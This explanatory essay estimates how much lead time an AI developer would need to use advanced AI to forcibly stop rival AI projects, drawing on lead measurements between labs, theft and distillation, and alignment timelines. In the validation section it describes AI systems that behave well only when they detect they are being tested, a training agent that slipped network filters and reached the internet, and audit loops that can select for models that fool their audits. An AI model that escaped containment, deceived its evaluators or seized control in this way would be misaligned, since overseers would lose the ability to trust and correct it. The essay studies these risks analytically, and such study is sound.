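# How much lead time a decisive AI-enabled act against rival development would require

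## What is a decisive act against rival AI development, and what does lead time mean?

A decisive act against rival AI development is a deliberate use of advanced AI that stops, or delays for a long time, every other project to build dangerous AI. The proposal comes from the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and the superhuman systems that may follow it. Some writers in this debate expect such systems to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless their developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. They argue that if a careful developer succeeds but a careless competitor finishes a year later, the catastrophe is only delayed by a year, so the first developer should use its head start to keep anyone else from finishing.

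That head start, or lead, is the calendar time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A decisive act also takes time, because someone has to make the system trustworthy, obtain the means to act, decide to act and carry out the act. A developer that needs three years for all this but has a one-year lead cannot perform the act, however capable its system is.

### The pivotal act

The older term is "pivotal act", from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry adds that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. The definition is deliberately strict and excludes curing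 cancer, because the race to build AI would carry on as before. People have not kept to it well in practice. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term became common only in 2020 and 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the entry.

A decisive act is narrower than a pivotal act because it has to stop or delay rival AI projects. In loose usage, a pivotal act means forcibly shutting down all other AI projects, but Arbital's examples are broader. In one, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, giving each copy about 27 years to work on alignment per calendar day, while rival projects keep running.

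Yudkowsky's stock example of a decisive act is to burn or melt all GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI. He does not advocate this. *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses it as a placeholder that mildly overestimates how powerful the real act would have to be. As an actual plan, it would be needlessly hard to align, because swarms of tiny machines would have to find chips throughout a complicated, open world. He chose it because every such act he knows of is politically unacceptable, and he can tell anyone who objects to this one that he is not proposing it.

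*AGI Ruin* argues that a decisive act is necessary because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a lethal system. Yudkowsky says that five more actors will have this capability two years after the first, and elsewhere that the nearest competitor will catch up in six months. On his argument, if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay a lethal system, unless hardware and software progress both halt worldwide. A leader that builds only a weak, safe system doesn't help either, because somebody else will build the strong one. The remaining option is to use a strong system, while few actors have one, to stop the others from building theirs. The intervals are Yudkowsky's assertions from 2022, made without a derivation, but the whole argument for haste depends on their being short.

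He also denies that a harmless tool could do the job. If a weak system were enough, people could already perform the act without it. They cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. An AI that can overcome such opponents has to think of things its makers could not, so it would not be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. This step in the argument matters most for lead time, because it means the leader cannot skip alignment by choosing a modest system and can only try to keep the requirement low. MIRI's phrase for this was a "minimal aligned AGI", which *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains as a system with the least capability that would end the period of acute risk. Some readers had taken it to mean the least alignment work a developer could get away with.

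The case for a decisive act depends mainly on two premises, both open to dispute. The first is that attack beats defence, so the leader could not simply use an aligned AI to protect people from a later, unaligned one. The second is that governments will not stop the dangerous projects by ordinary means.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A similar idea comes from thinking about power politics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had earlier described the world order that such an advantage could produce. In this order, called a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top can, among other things, prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A decisive act is one use of a decisive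 strategic advantage, though the holder may choose not to use it.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe how proponents expect a small lead to produce that capacity. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and the first project to reach this point pulls further ahead of its nearest rival. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences until it can neutralise opponents easily. It could then forcibly stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by military action. Some proponents hope that a coalition of democracies would instead negotiate from this position and press other states into a non-proliferation regime.

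In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give an advantage as complete as the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Kokotajlo (2019) claims that on several occasions since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. If AI makes technology advance ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years. A project can pull away from each of its rivals without out-inventing all of them combined if it keeps its own discoveries secret while using everyone's published ones. Kokotajlo gives a chance of 30% or more that a single project ends up with the ability to gain a decisive strategic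 advantage, and says that this is an argument by analogy.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more doubtful in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its output rose a thousandfold. He expected a decisive advantage only from a very fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised the world. His point about speed still holds, although developers now spend many times that budget and would need a smaller increase to match the militaries.

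All of these estimates concern how far ahead one must be to win a contest. They do not cover the time it takes to turn a better AI into a victory. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War already had its weapons, but it still spent about five months assembling its forces in the region before it attacked.

### Critch's objection

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to AI developers planning such acts at all, partly because he argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can accept that aim. Other institutions will distrust the company, and its own staff will come to distrust one another as the team grows. Competitors will learn of the plan when employees change jobs, and will then have reason to fear the company and race harder. Once the company has a powerful system, it will feel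 pressure to use it quickly.

Critch also finds a gap in the argument that a pivotal act is necessary. Even if a later project could be fatal if the world lets it run, the first developer does not have to be the one to stop it. A developer with startling capabilities can demonstrate them to influential outsiders and so win support for regulation. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to prepare them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which, for example, several states and companies each install part of a protective system in their own jurisdictions and no single institution performs a pivotal act.

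Defenders usually reply that "humanity should do it" is not a plan for someone who cannot persuade the United Nations or a major government to care. They add that every extra step slows the careful project, which is likely to be short of time already. Argument alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how governments would respond to evidence they have not yet seen. Critch's objection matters for lead time because rivals who fear the act may race harder, in which case the intention to perform it shortens the lead it depends on.

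### The stages and the critical path

A decisive act passes through six stages:

1. Align: make the AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend.
2. Validate: gather enough evidence of alignment to trust the system with this particular use.
3. Build means: obtain whatever the act requires besides the AI system itself.
4. Decide: secure the agreement of everyone whose consent or cooperation the act needs.
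5. Execute: carry out the act until the last rival has stopped.
6. Enforce: keep the rivals from rebuilding.

Adding up the time for each stage can overstate the total, because some stages can overlap. Project planners instead look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. For a Sunday roast, the cook needs 20 minutes to prepare the meat, which then spends two hours in the oven and rests for 15 minutes. Potatoes take 40 minutes and laying the table takes 10. The tasks add up to 205 minutes, but the cook can do the potatoes and the table while the meat is in the oven, so dinner is ready after 155. Ten helpers might cut the preparation to five minutes and bring dinner forward by 15 minutes, but the meat would still need two hours in the oven, because roasting is a serial step, one that extra labour does not shorten.

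Because advanced AI supplies an enormous amount of extra labour, the lead time required depends mostly on the steps that must happen in sequence. A million copies of a capable system can write code and analyse data in parallel, but they may still have to wait for an experiment to run, a factory to deliver or a cabinet to meet.

Write A, V, B, D and E for the time that aligning, validating, building, deciding and executing take. If each stage must wait for the one before, the required lead is

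A + V + B + D + E.

If the leader can build its means and reach its decision while it is still aligning and validating the system, the required lead falls to

max(A + V, B, D) + E,

where "max" picks out the longest of the three parallel strands. The saving has a price. A leader that overlaps the stages is preparing to act before it knows whether it can trust its system, and if that system designs the means, nobody can trust the means either until validation ends. Most plans would fall between the two formulas.

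Whichever applies, the required lead must not exceed the usable lead, which is what remains after allowing for theft, copying, hidden rival progress and measurement errors. In the scenario Kokotajlo sketches, spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months. If a rival steals the system outright, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get it running. The usable lead must be long enough against every rival capable of building dangerous AI, including any the leader has not noticed.

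Lead time starts on the day the leader has the AI capability the act needs. Work finished earlier, such as alignment research on weaker systems or an agreement on who may authorise what, uses none of it. Developing a stronger system after that day does not in itself delay the rival in reaching the capability the act needs. It may speed up the later stages, but the leader then has a new system to align and validate.

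Neither formula includes the time spent on enforcement. The lead measures how long the rivals need to catch up, and execution stops them from catching up, so the months or decades of enforcement that follow do not count against it. But the leader must be ready to enforce as soon as execution ends, because the rivals' engineers keep their knowledge and surviving factories can make new chips. If the leader disables its rivals' computers and only then begins to recruit inspectors, the rivals start rebuilding at once, beginning a second race against a leader they regard as an aggressor. Whatever enforcement needs on its first day is therefore part of the building stage, and the leader has to finish it within the lead.

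### Three actors and three routes

How long each stage takes depends on who acts. A company has the AI system and the people who understand it, and a few executives can decide quickly, but it has no armed forces and is subject to the laws of a government that can arrest its staff and seize its computers. A state has armed forces, intelligence services and legal authority, but it may not have the AI system, and more people have to agree before it acts. A company backed by a state combines these strengths, but both organisations must reach the same decision and keep the same secret.

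The lead time required also depends on how the leader acts. If it uses only software, it has little to manufacture, but it can affect only what it can reach through computer networks. Using existing military force also avoids most of the building stage. The main difficulty is then deciding to act, since the target may be in another state's territory and that state may retaliate. Newly built physical means, such as the machines in Yudkowsky's placeholder, could in principle do what no present weapon can, but the leader would have to design, test and manufacture them first.

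Not every actor can take every route. A company has no army, so it can use existing military force only if a state backs it, and it must then wait for the state to decide.

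## How large are the leads that frontier developers hold?

The best publicly available American models are roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, are usually one to four months apart. These figures don't cover systems that developers haven't released. Either lead could disappear within weeks if a rival stole the leader's model.

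### Measuring a lead

Every estimate of a lead starts with a capability score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method from school examinations. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that together best predict all the scores. It can therefore rank two models that have no benchmarks in common. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

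Analysts can convert model scores into a lead in months in several ways. They can take the rival's newest model and find the last date on which the leader had no better model. They can also draw a trend line through each side's record-setting models and measure the time between the lines. The crudest method is to find the models ranked next to the rival's model on a leaderboard and count the days between their release dates and its own.

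Estimates of a lead can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 157.3, between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). Kimi K3 therefore came out 5.3 months after GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro. But each score has a margin of error of two to three points. If an analyst treats Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 Pro as tied, the lag falls to 2.8 months, because OpenAI did not release a model better than GPT-5.4 Pro until 23 April.

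The analyst scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models and estimated a lead of 6.1 months. The same analyst found that Kimi K3 scored between two Anthropic models released 49 and 37 days before it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

| Method | Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|
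| Neighbours' release dates, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI, counting GPT-5.4 Pro as a tie | 2.8 months |
| ECI, release of the next better American model | 4.4 months |
| ECI, release of the next weaker American model | 5.3 months |
| ECI, distance between national trend lines | 6.1 months |

These methods all measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, but a decisive act depends on how long the rival still needs to catch up. The two are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. scaling01 estimated the catch-up time for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users on 7 April 2026. Chinese developers would match it after 11 months on the national trend, or after 8.6 months on Moonshot's steeper trend.

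Those are forecasts, but Epoch AI's scores can also be used to measure how long past catch-ups took. The table below lists each American model from o3 onwards that set a record, along with the first Chinese model to equal its score. It omits two models that beat the previous record by less than half a point.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
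| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

Chinese models that have caught up with a frontier model took just over seven months on average. The times seem to be falling, but the recent ones are biased towards short leads because the data exclude catch-ups that are still in progress. For example, when Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then almost six months old.

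### The American lead over China

Epoch AI's own published average is also seven months. It covers 2023 to the end of 2025, during which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to run, were four months behind the best closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier seven-month estimate of China's lag because the newer analysis uses a more generous rule for a match. It counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was eight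 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Under the same generous rule, Epoch AI had put the open-weight lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had grown slightly.

The US government estimates the lead at eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software engineering test, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private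 results deserve more weight. Epoch AI makes the same point about open-weight models in general and warns that its own estimate of four months may be too low.

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Epoch AI also scores DeepSeek V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, but doesn't rank it as the best Chinese model of that month because Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K2.6 four days earlier.

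Stanford University's AI Index seems to contradict both. It put Anthropic's top model just 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026, which is close to parity, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

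A small percentage gap in score can still mean a lag of many months. Kimi K3's ECI score was only 3% below that of Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time, but Kimi K3 was four or five months behind by the usual matching rule. GPT-4's score is 22% below Claude Fable 5's, and more than three years separate those two models. Percentages are therefore nearly useless for planning an act that takes a certain number of months, and they also depend on where a scale puts its zero.

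The lag also depends on the task. In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, which upset a common assumption that China was six to 12 months behind. But scaling01 found that the same model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well behind in cybersecurity too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones in that field, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A leader that wants to use a particular ability needs to know its lead in that ability, and the general index may be a poor guide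 to it.

Reports from November 2026 suggest that the gap could soon widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to restrict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. However, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that Chinese developers could get round the chip controls by training on the output of American models.

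These reports are compatible with October's 3%, which covers models already on the market that developers trained before the new restrictions. The reported delays affect models still in training and, if real, will appear in the scores in 2027.

### The gap between American developers

A company that acts alone has American rivals as well as Chinese ones, and the American ones are usually closer in capability. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI has held the top position most of the time since September 2024. Google held it twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

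Anthropic took 3.6 months to come within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5, 1.8 months to come within a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, and 1.5 months to overtake GPT-5.5 Pro. In mid-August 2026, the best released models from Google, xAI and Meta all scored slightly below the Chinese model Kimi K3, so only OpenAI and Anthropic held the American lead over China.

On the same day in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). So the two companies are probably less than a year apart. But the dates show only when the companies published. One may have had its proof for weeks and rushed to release it after hearing of the other, and a single theorem tests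 only a narrow skill.

Unreleased models are a bigger difficulty, because every index relies on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company's first comparable model on general release, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Using a conversion from Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI scale, roughly level with GPT-5.5 Pro. Judging by public release dates, OpenAI reached that level first, on 23 April. If the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic later described, which scaling01 says is uncertain, Anthropic had such a model two months before OpenAI released one. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before its release, so the true order is unknown.

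Estimates of leads based on release dates could therefore be off by about three months in either direction. They probably understate the American lead over China. scaling01 argues that American developers test for safety longer before release, which could add a month, and that they have been holding back their strongest models. But Chinese developers can also hold models back, and a leader has to guess at other developers' unreleased systems.

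### From lead to usable lead

A rival does not have to repeat the leader's work. It can query the leader's model in bulk and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. It can also steal the model's weights, or learn the leader's methods from publications, gossip, departing staff or spies.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far such shortcuts make up for a shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), combined. Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About four billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to transfer much of one strong reasoning model's skill to smaller ones, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The essay's guess is that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but does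 not eliminate it. Copying methods helps less, because the leader also copies from its rivals.

In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless, and some of the analysts Osmonbekov quotes credit the companies' more efficient algorithms instead. The Business Times' report gives the agencies' accusation some support. One of its sources says that better safeguards against distillation partly caused Z.AI's delay, and they could hardly have delayed a company that wasn't relying on distillation.

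The measured lead already reflects whatever distillation and copying Chinese developers were doing when they got to within seven months of the frontier, so subtracting the effect of copying from it would be a mistake. The usable lead is shorter than the measured one only if rivals copy more than they have so far, and it may be longer if they copy less. Before a decisive act, a developer would presumably keep its best system in-house, where outsiders could not query it.

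The leader may also stop advancing while it aligns and checks its system. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers what would happen if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the leader's releases stopped, a rival that relied mostly on them would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own would keep advancing. The present lag is the same in either case, so the leader cannot tell from it which kind of rival it faces.

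Theft has a much larger effect. Suppose a rival would need L months to catch up in its usual way and has already made H months of hidden progress. Suppose also that the leader's methods leak m months into the lead and that the rival then needs M months to train a model with them. Finally, suppose that it steals the weights after w months and needs W months to get them running. The rival will have the capability as soon as the fastest of these routes delivers it, so the usable lead is

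min(L − H, m + M, w + W).

Past releases give some idea of M. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed the first model of that type, and a small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Epoch AI's essay allows three months for the training run alone, even if the rival understands the method at once. W is shorter because the thief skips training and needs only suitable hardware.

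If a developer has a measured lead of seven months and its rival has made one month of hidden progress, the usable lead is six months, provided nothing leaks. If the methods leak after one month and training takes three, the usable lead falls to four months. If the rival also steals the weights after two months and has them running two weeks later, it falls to two and a half. A cautious leader would start from five months instead of seven, near the low end of the ECI estimates. That change matters only if the leader can prevent theft, because theft after two months leaves the same two and a half months under either estimate.

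A thief with less compute than the model's owner would run fewer copies of the stolen model, and run them more slowly. This would leave the thief weaker in a long contest, but it would offer little protection if a single badly controlled system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Calendar lead and capability gap

The capability gap between a leader and its rivals is the length of the lead multiplied by the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced by six ECI points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 a year afterwards. A seven-month lead is worth 3.5 points at the old rate and about eight at the new one. If the new rate tripled to 42 points a year, the same lead would be worth 24.5 points, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is why writers such as Kokotajlo think that a lead of months could be decisive, although a larger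 gap does not give the leader more time to act.

Faster research can also change the lead measured in months, which grows if only the leader speeds up and shrinks if both sides do. Suppose both sides advance at 14 points a year and the rival is seven months, or about eight points, behind. If AI triples the speed of the leader's research for three months while the rival's pace stays the same, the rival ends up 15 points behind and needs 13 months to cover that distance. Epoch AI's essay suggests that AI-assisted research could widen the gap in this way within a few years. If both sides instead double their speed at the same moment, the rival covers the original eight points in three and a half months, which halves the leader's lead time.

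The clearest sign of acceleration so far comes from a single company. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

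This is good evidence that OpenAI's models have started to improve faster at prediction. But a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean they are improving seven times faster at anything else. Public scores had shown no such jump by mid-August. No released model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June, and the frontier was two points below its trend. The improvement may have been in models that OpenAI had not yet released.

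METR's calculation also cannot show whether the gap between developers has changed, because it doesn't include rivals' losses. OpenAI's lead in months may be no longer than before if Anthropic and the Chinese companies have made the same improvement. But if only OpenAI has made it, its lead is now longer than past lags suggest, at least until another developer learns how it was done.

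## How long would it take to align and validate a system trusted with such an act?

Aligning and validating a system for a decisive act would probably take about a year from the day the leading developer has the capability the act needs. It might take three months if everything goes well, and three years if the developer has to redesign the system. Nobody has done anything like it, so these figures depend on forecasts and on how long developers took to fix much less dangerous systems in 2026. Quite possibly, no developer could finish within a realistic lead.

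### What the leader would have to show

A decisive act happens once, against opponents who resist, and nobody can undo it. By contrast, a company that releases a model to customers can recover from some mistakes, because it can start with a few users, watch what goes wrong, retrain the model and withdraw it if necessary.

Ordinary testing provides little assurance that a system can be trusted with such an act. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. That means a rate under 1% after 300 trials and under 0.1% after 3,000. But the formula holds only if the trials are representative of the actual operation, and nobody can rehearse disabling every rival project. A system that intended to seize control at the first real opportunity would also behave well in all 3,000 trials if it could tell they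 were trials.

OpenAI relies on fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that each method falls short, and discusses models' awareness of being tested as a difficulty for the fixed tests. Real use often reveals more. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. With a decisive act, failures that first appeared in real use would appear too late for developers to pause the system and write new tests.

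So the leader needs an argument for trusting the system that does not depend on having seen the act succeed before. The argument has to cover how the system behaves when opponents try to deceive or hijack it, and whether it gives up its powers after the act. It also has to show that the system is honest about what its plan would do, because the operators may be unable to work that out themselves.

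Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a structured, evidence-based argument of this kind a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal and admits that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. One of the company's safety cases had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Shortly before the paper was published, on 20 September, an agent found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. That was soon enough for a stray query to a chatbot, but a decisive act might have done its damage by then.

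The time needed depends heavily on how much confidence decision-makers choose to require. When Yudkowsky compares careful AI projects with careless ones, he requires only a better than 25% chance of success of the careful ones. A leader convinced that a rival will otherwise cause a catastrophe might act on evidence that no regulator would accept for an aircraft.

### Would a system limited to one task be easier?

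MIRI's researchers hoped to reduce the work by building a "task AGI", a system that carries out orders of limited scope and then stops, rather than a general agent that pursues long-term goals on its own initiative.

Building a system for a single task saves the most time in specifying values. An agent left to run the world would need a correct account of everything people care about, whereas a task system needs only an account of what counts as doing its task safely. That account is still hard to write, because it must cover every side effect the operators would object to but did not think to mention. A task system can also stop and request clarification when an order is ambiguous. Because its task has an end, it may need only limited powers and no self-improvement.

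The limits are difficult to build. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, points out that more power and intelligence help with almost any goal, so a developer has to counter the pull towards them throughout the system. A system can also often use more general skills to derive one that its developers withheld. Nate Soares of MIRI gives examples of how limits could go wrong in his 2017 list, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. In one, developers forbid their system to think about ways of deceiving people, and it can no longer ask them clarifying questions. In another, they stop it from thinking hard about geopolitics and it stops thinking altogether, because an unrelated component had come to depend on hypothetical questions about geopolitics.

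A limited system also shares the central alignment problem with a general one. Training has to produce a system that pursues the assigned task rather than another goal that happened to earn the same rewards. Some researchers doubt that a narrow task helps at all. They argue that what a given person wants may be a more natural concept for an AI to learn than a physical task with exceptions, so the more ambitious goal of doing what that person wants could be easier to instil.

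Today's frontier models are general agents, so a developer that wants a limited agent has to restrict a general model's tools, access and instructions. OpenAI had done this with the agent that got onto the internet.

A narrow task would probably save the most time if people could check the AI's work before acting on it. If the AI only designs a device, engineers can test the device, so the developer can tolerate more doubt about the AI. But the developer has to trust the AI itself if it must respond to opponents minute by minute. The difficulty therefore depends partly on the choice of act, and the developer may discover late that it chose badly. Soares's list includes a team that finds its planned act needs a kind of reasoning it cannot make safe in time, such as detailed modelling of human psychology, and has to redesign and retrain the system for a different act.

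### Published estimates

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how an imaginary company called Magma might handle this stage. Magma believes it can build transformative AI within a year, using methods much like those used in 2022. It can delay deployment for safety by six to 24 months before a less careful competitor is likely to deploy something similar. It would use the delay to give its models more accurate feedback, search for situations in which they misbehave, study their internal workings and have AI systems check one another.

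Karnofsky set up his scenario by assuming that Magma has six to 24 months. He did not estimate how long aligning and validating the system would take. Two forecasters who extended his scenario estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, one at 25% and the other at 56%. Each also gave a range for where their forecast might end up after a few months of full-time thought, and together the ranges run from 10% to 78%.

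They also asked how much the chance of success would fall if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. The pessimist estimated a relative drop of 3%, from 25% to about 24.3%, and the optimist estimated a relative drop of 0.4%, from 56% to 55.8%. The pessimist thought success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. The optimist thought the number of people was probably either far too low or far higher than necessary.

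If they are right, hiring can't do much to help a leader finish this stage within its lead. But they asked about adding people, and extra months may help where extra people do not, for example when everybody is waiting for a training run.

Yudkowsky thinks an aligned project would need at least 50% more serial time than one that cuts every corner, or two years more, whichever is less, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computing power. If the careless project needed another year, the careful one would need at least 18 months. The two-year figure applies only if the careless project would take more than four years.

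His evidence comes from engineering that has to work the first time, such as space probes and nuclear power stations. It shows convincingly that safety takes extra resources, but the figures do not always measure time. For instance, NASA paid about 100 times the usual price per line for some nearly bug-free software, which is little evidence of how much later the software was ready. The careful project could also do some of the extra work before its lead time starts.

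Soares suggests a longer period. He imagines a team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences, and lists 17 kinds of discovery that could force it to stop and rebuild large parts of the system. Several of these would each delay the team by "many months". An introduction added later says that a careful developer should hope to reach AGI with more than a year of lead. Soares also warns that the list is too optimistic, because he expects the team to understand its system so poorly that it could not repair even a fault it had found. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that alignment would not be solved in a few years, which would make even a lead of that length too short, and he placed his hopes in making people more intelligent.

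Sam Bowman of Anthropic is more hopeful about early AGI, by which he means systems at about the level of human experts. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he proposes that developers audit a model with half a dozen or more largely independent methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the later part of training and changes it, repeating the process until the audits find nothing. The developer then keeps monitoring the model once it is in use. Bowman expects a fairly small number of rounds to be enough, though each could mean throwing away much of an expensive training run.

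If a round needs a months of auditing, d of diagnosis and r of retraining, n rounds take

n × (a + d + r).

Bowman does not estimate these times, but the number of rounds also affects how far the developer can trust the result. Suppose that training produces a misaligned model with probability m, that the audits overlook such a model with probability e, that they always pass a good one, and that each round is independent. The model that finally passes is then misaligned with probability

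me / (me + 1 − m).

If a developer retrains until a model passes its audits, and the audits miss one misaligned model in 20, the time required and the remaining risk both depend on how often training produces a misaligned model. If it does so half the time, the developer needs about two rounds on average, and the accepted model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If it does so nine times in ten, the developer needs about seven rounds, and the chance rises to 31%. The developer will do better than this if it learns from each failure, and worse if it gradually selects for models that can fool its audits. Bowman cites this selection effect as a reason to worry when many rounds are necessary.

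Bowman expects the method to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do, and a decisive act may well need such a system. Yudkowsky thinks it does, because he knows of no decisive act that people could perform without one. If he is right, Bowman's cycle could produce trustworthy AI systems to do the research, but they would still have to align the system that performs the act.

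### How long fixes took in 2026

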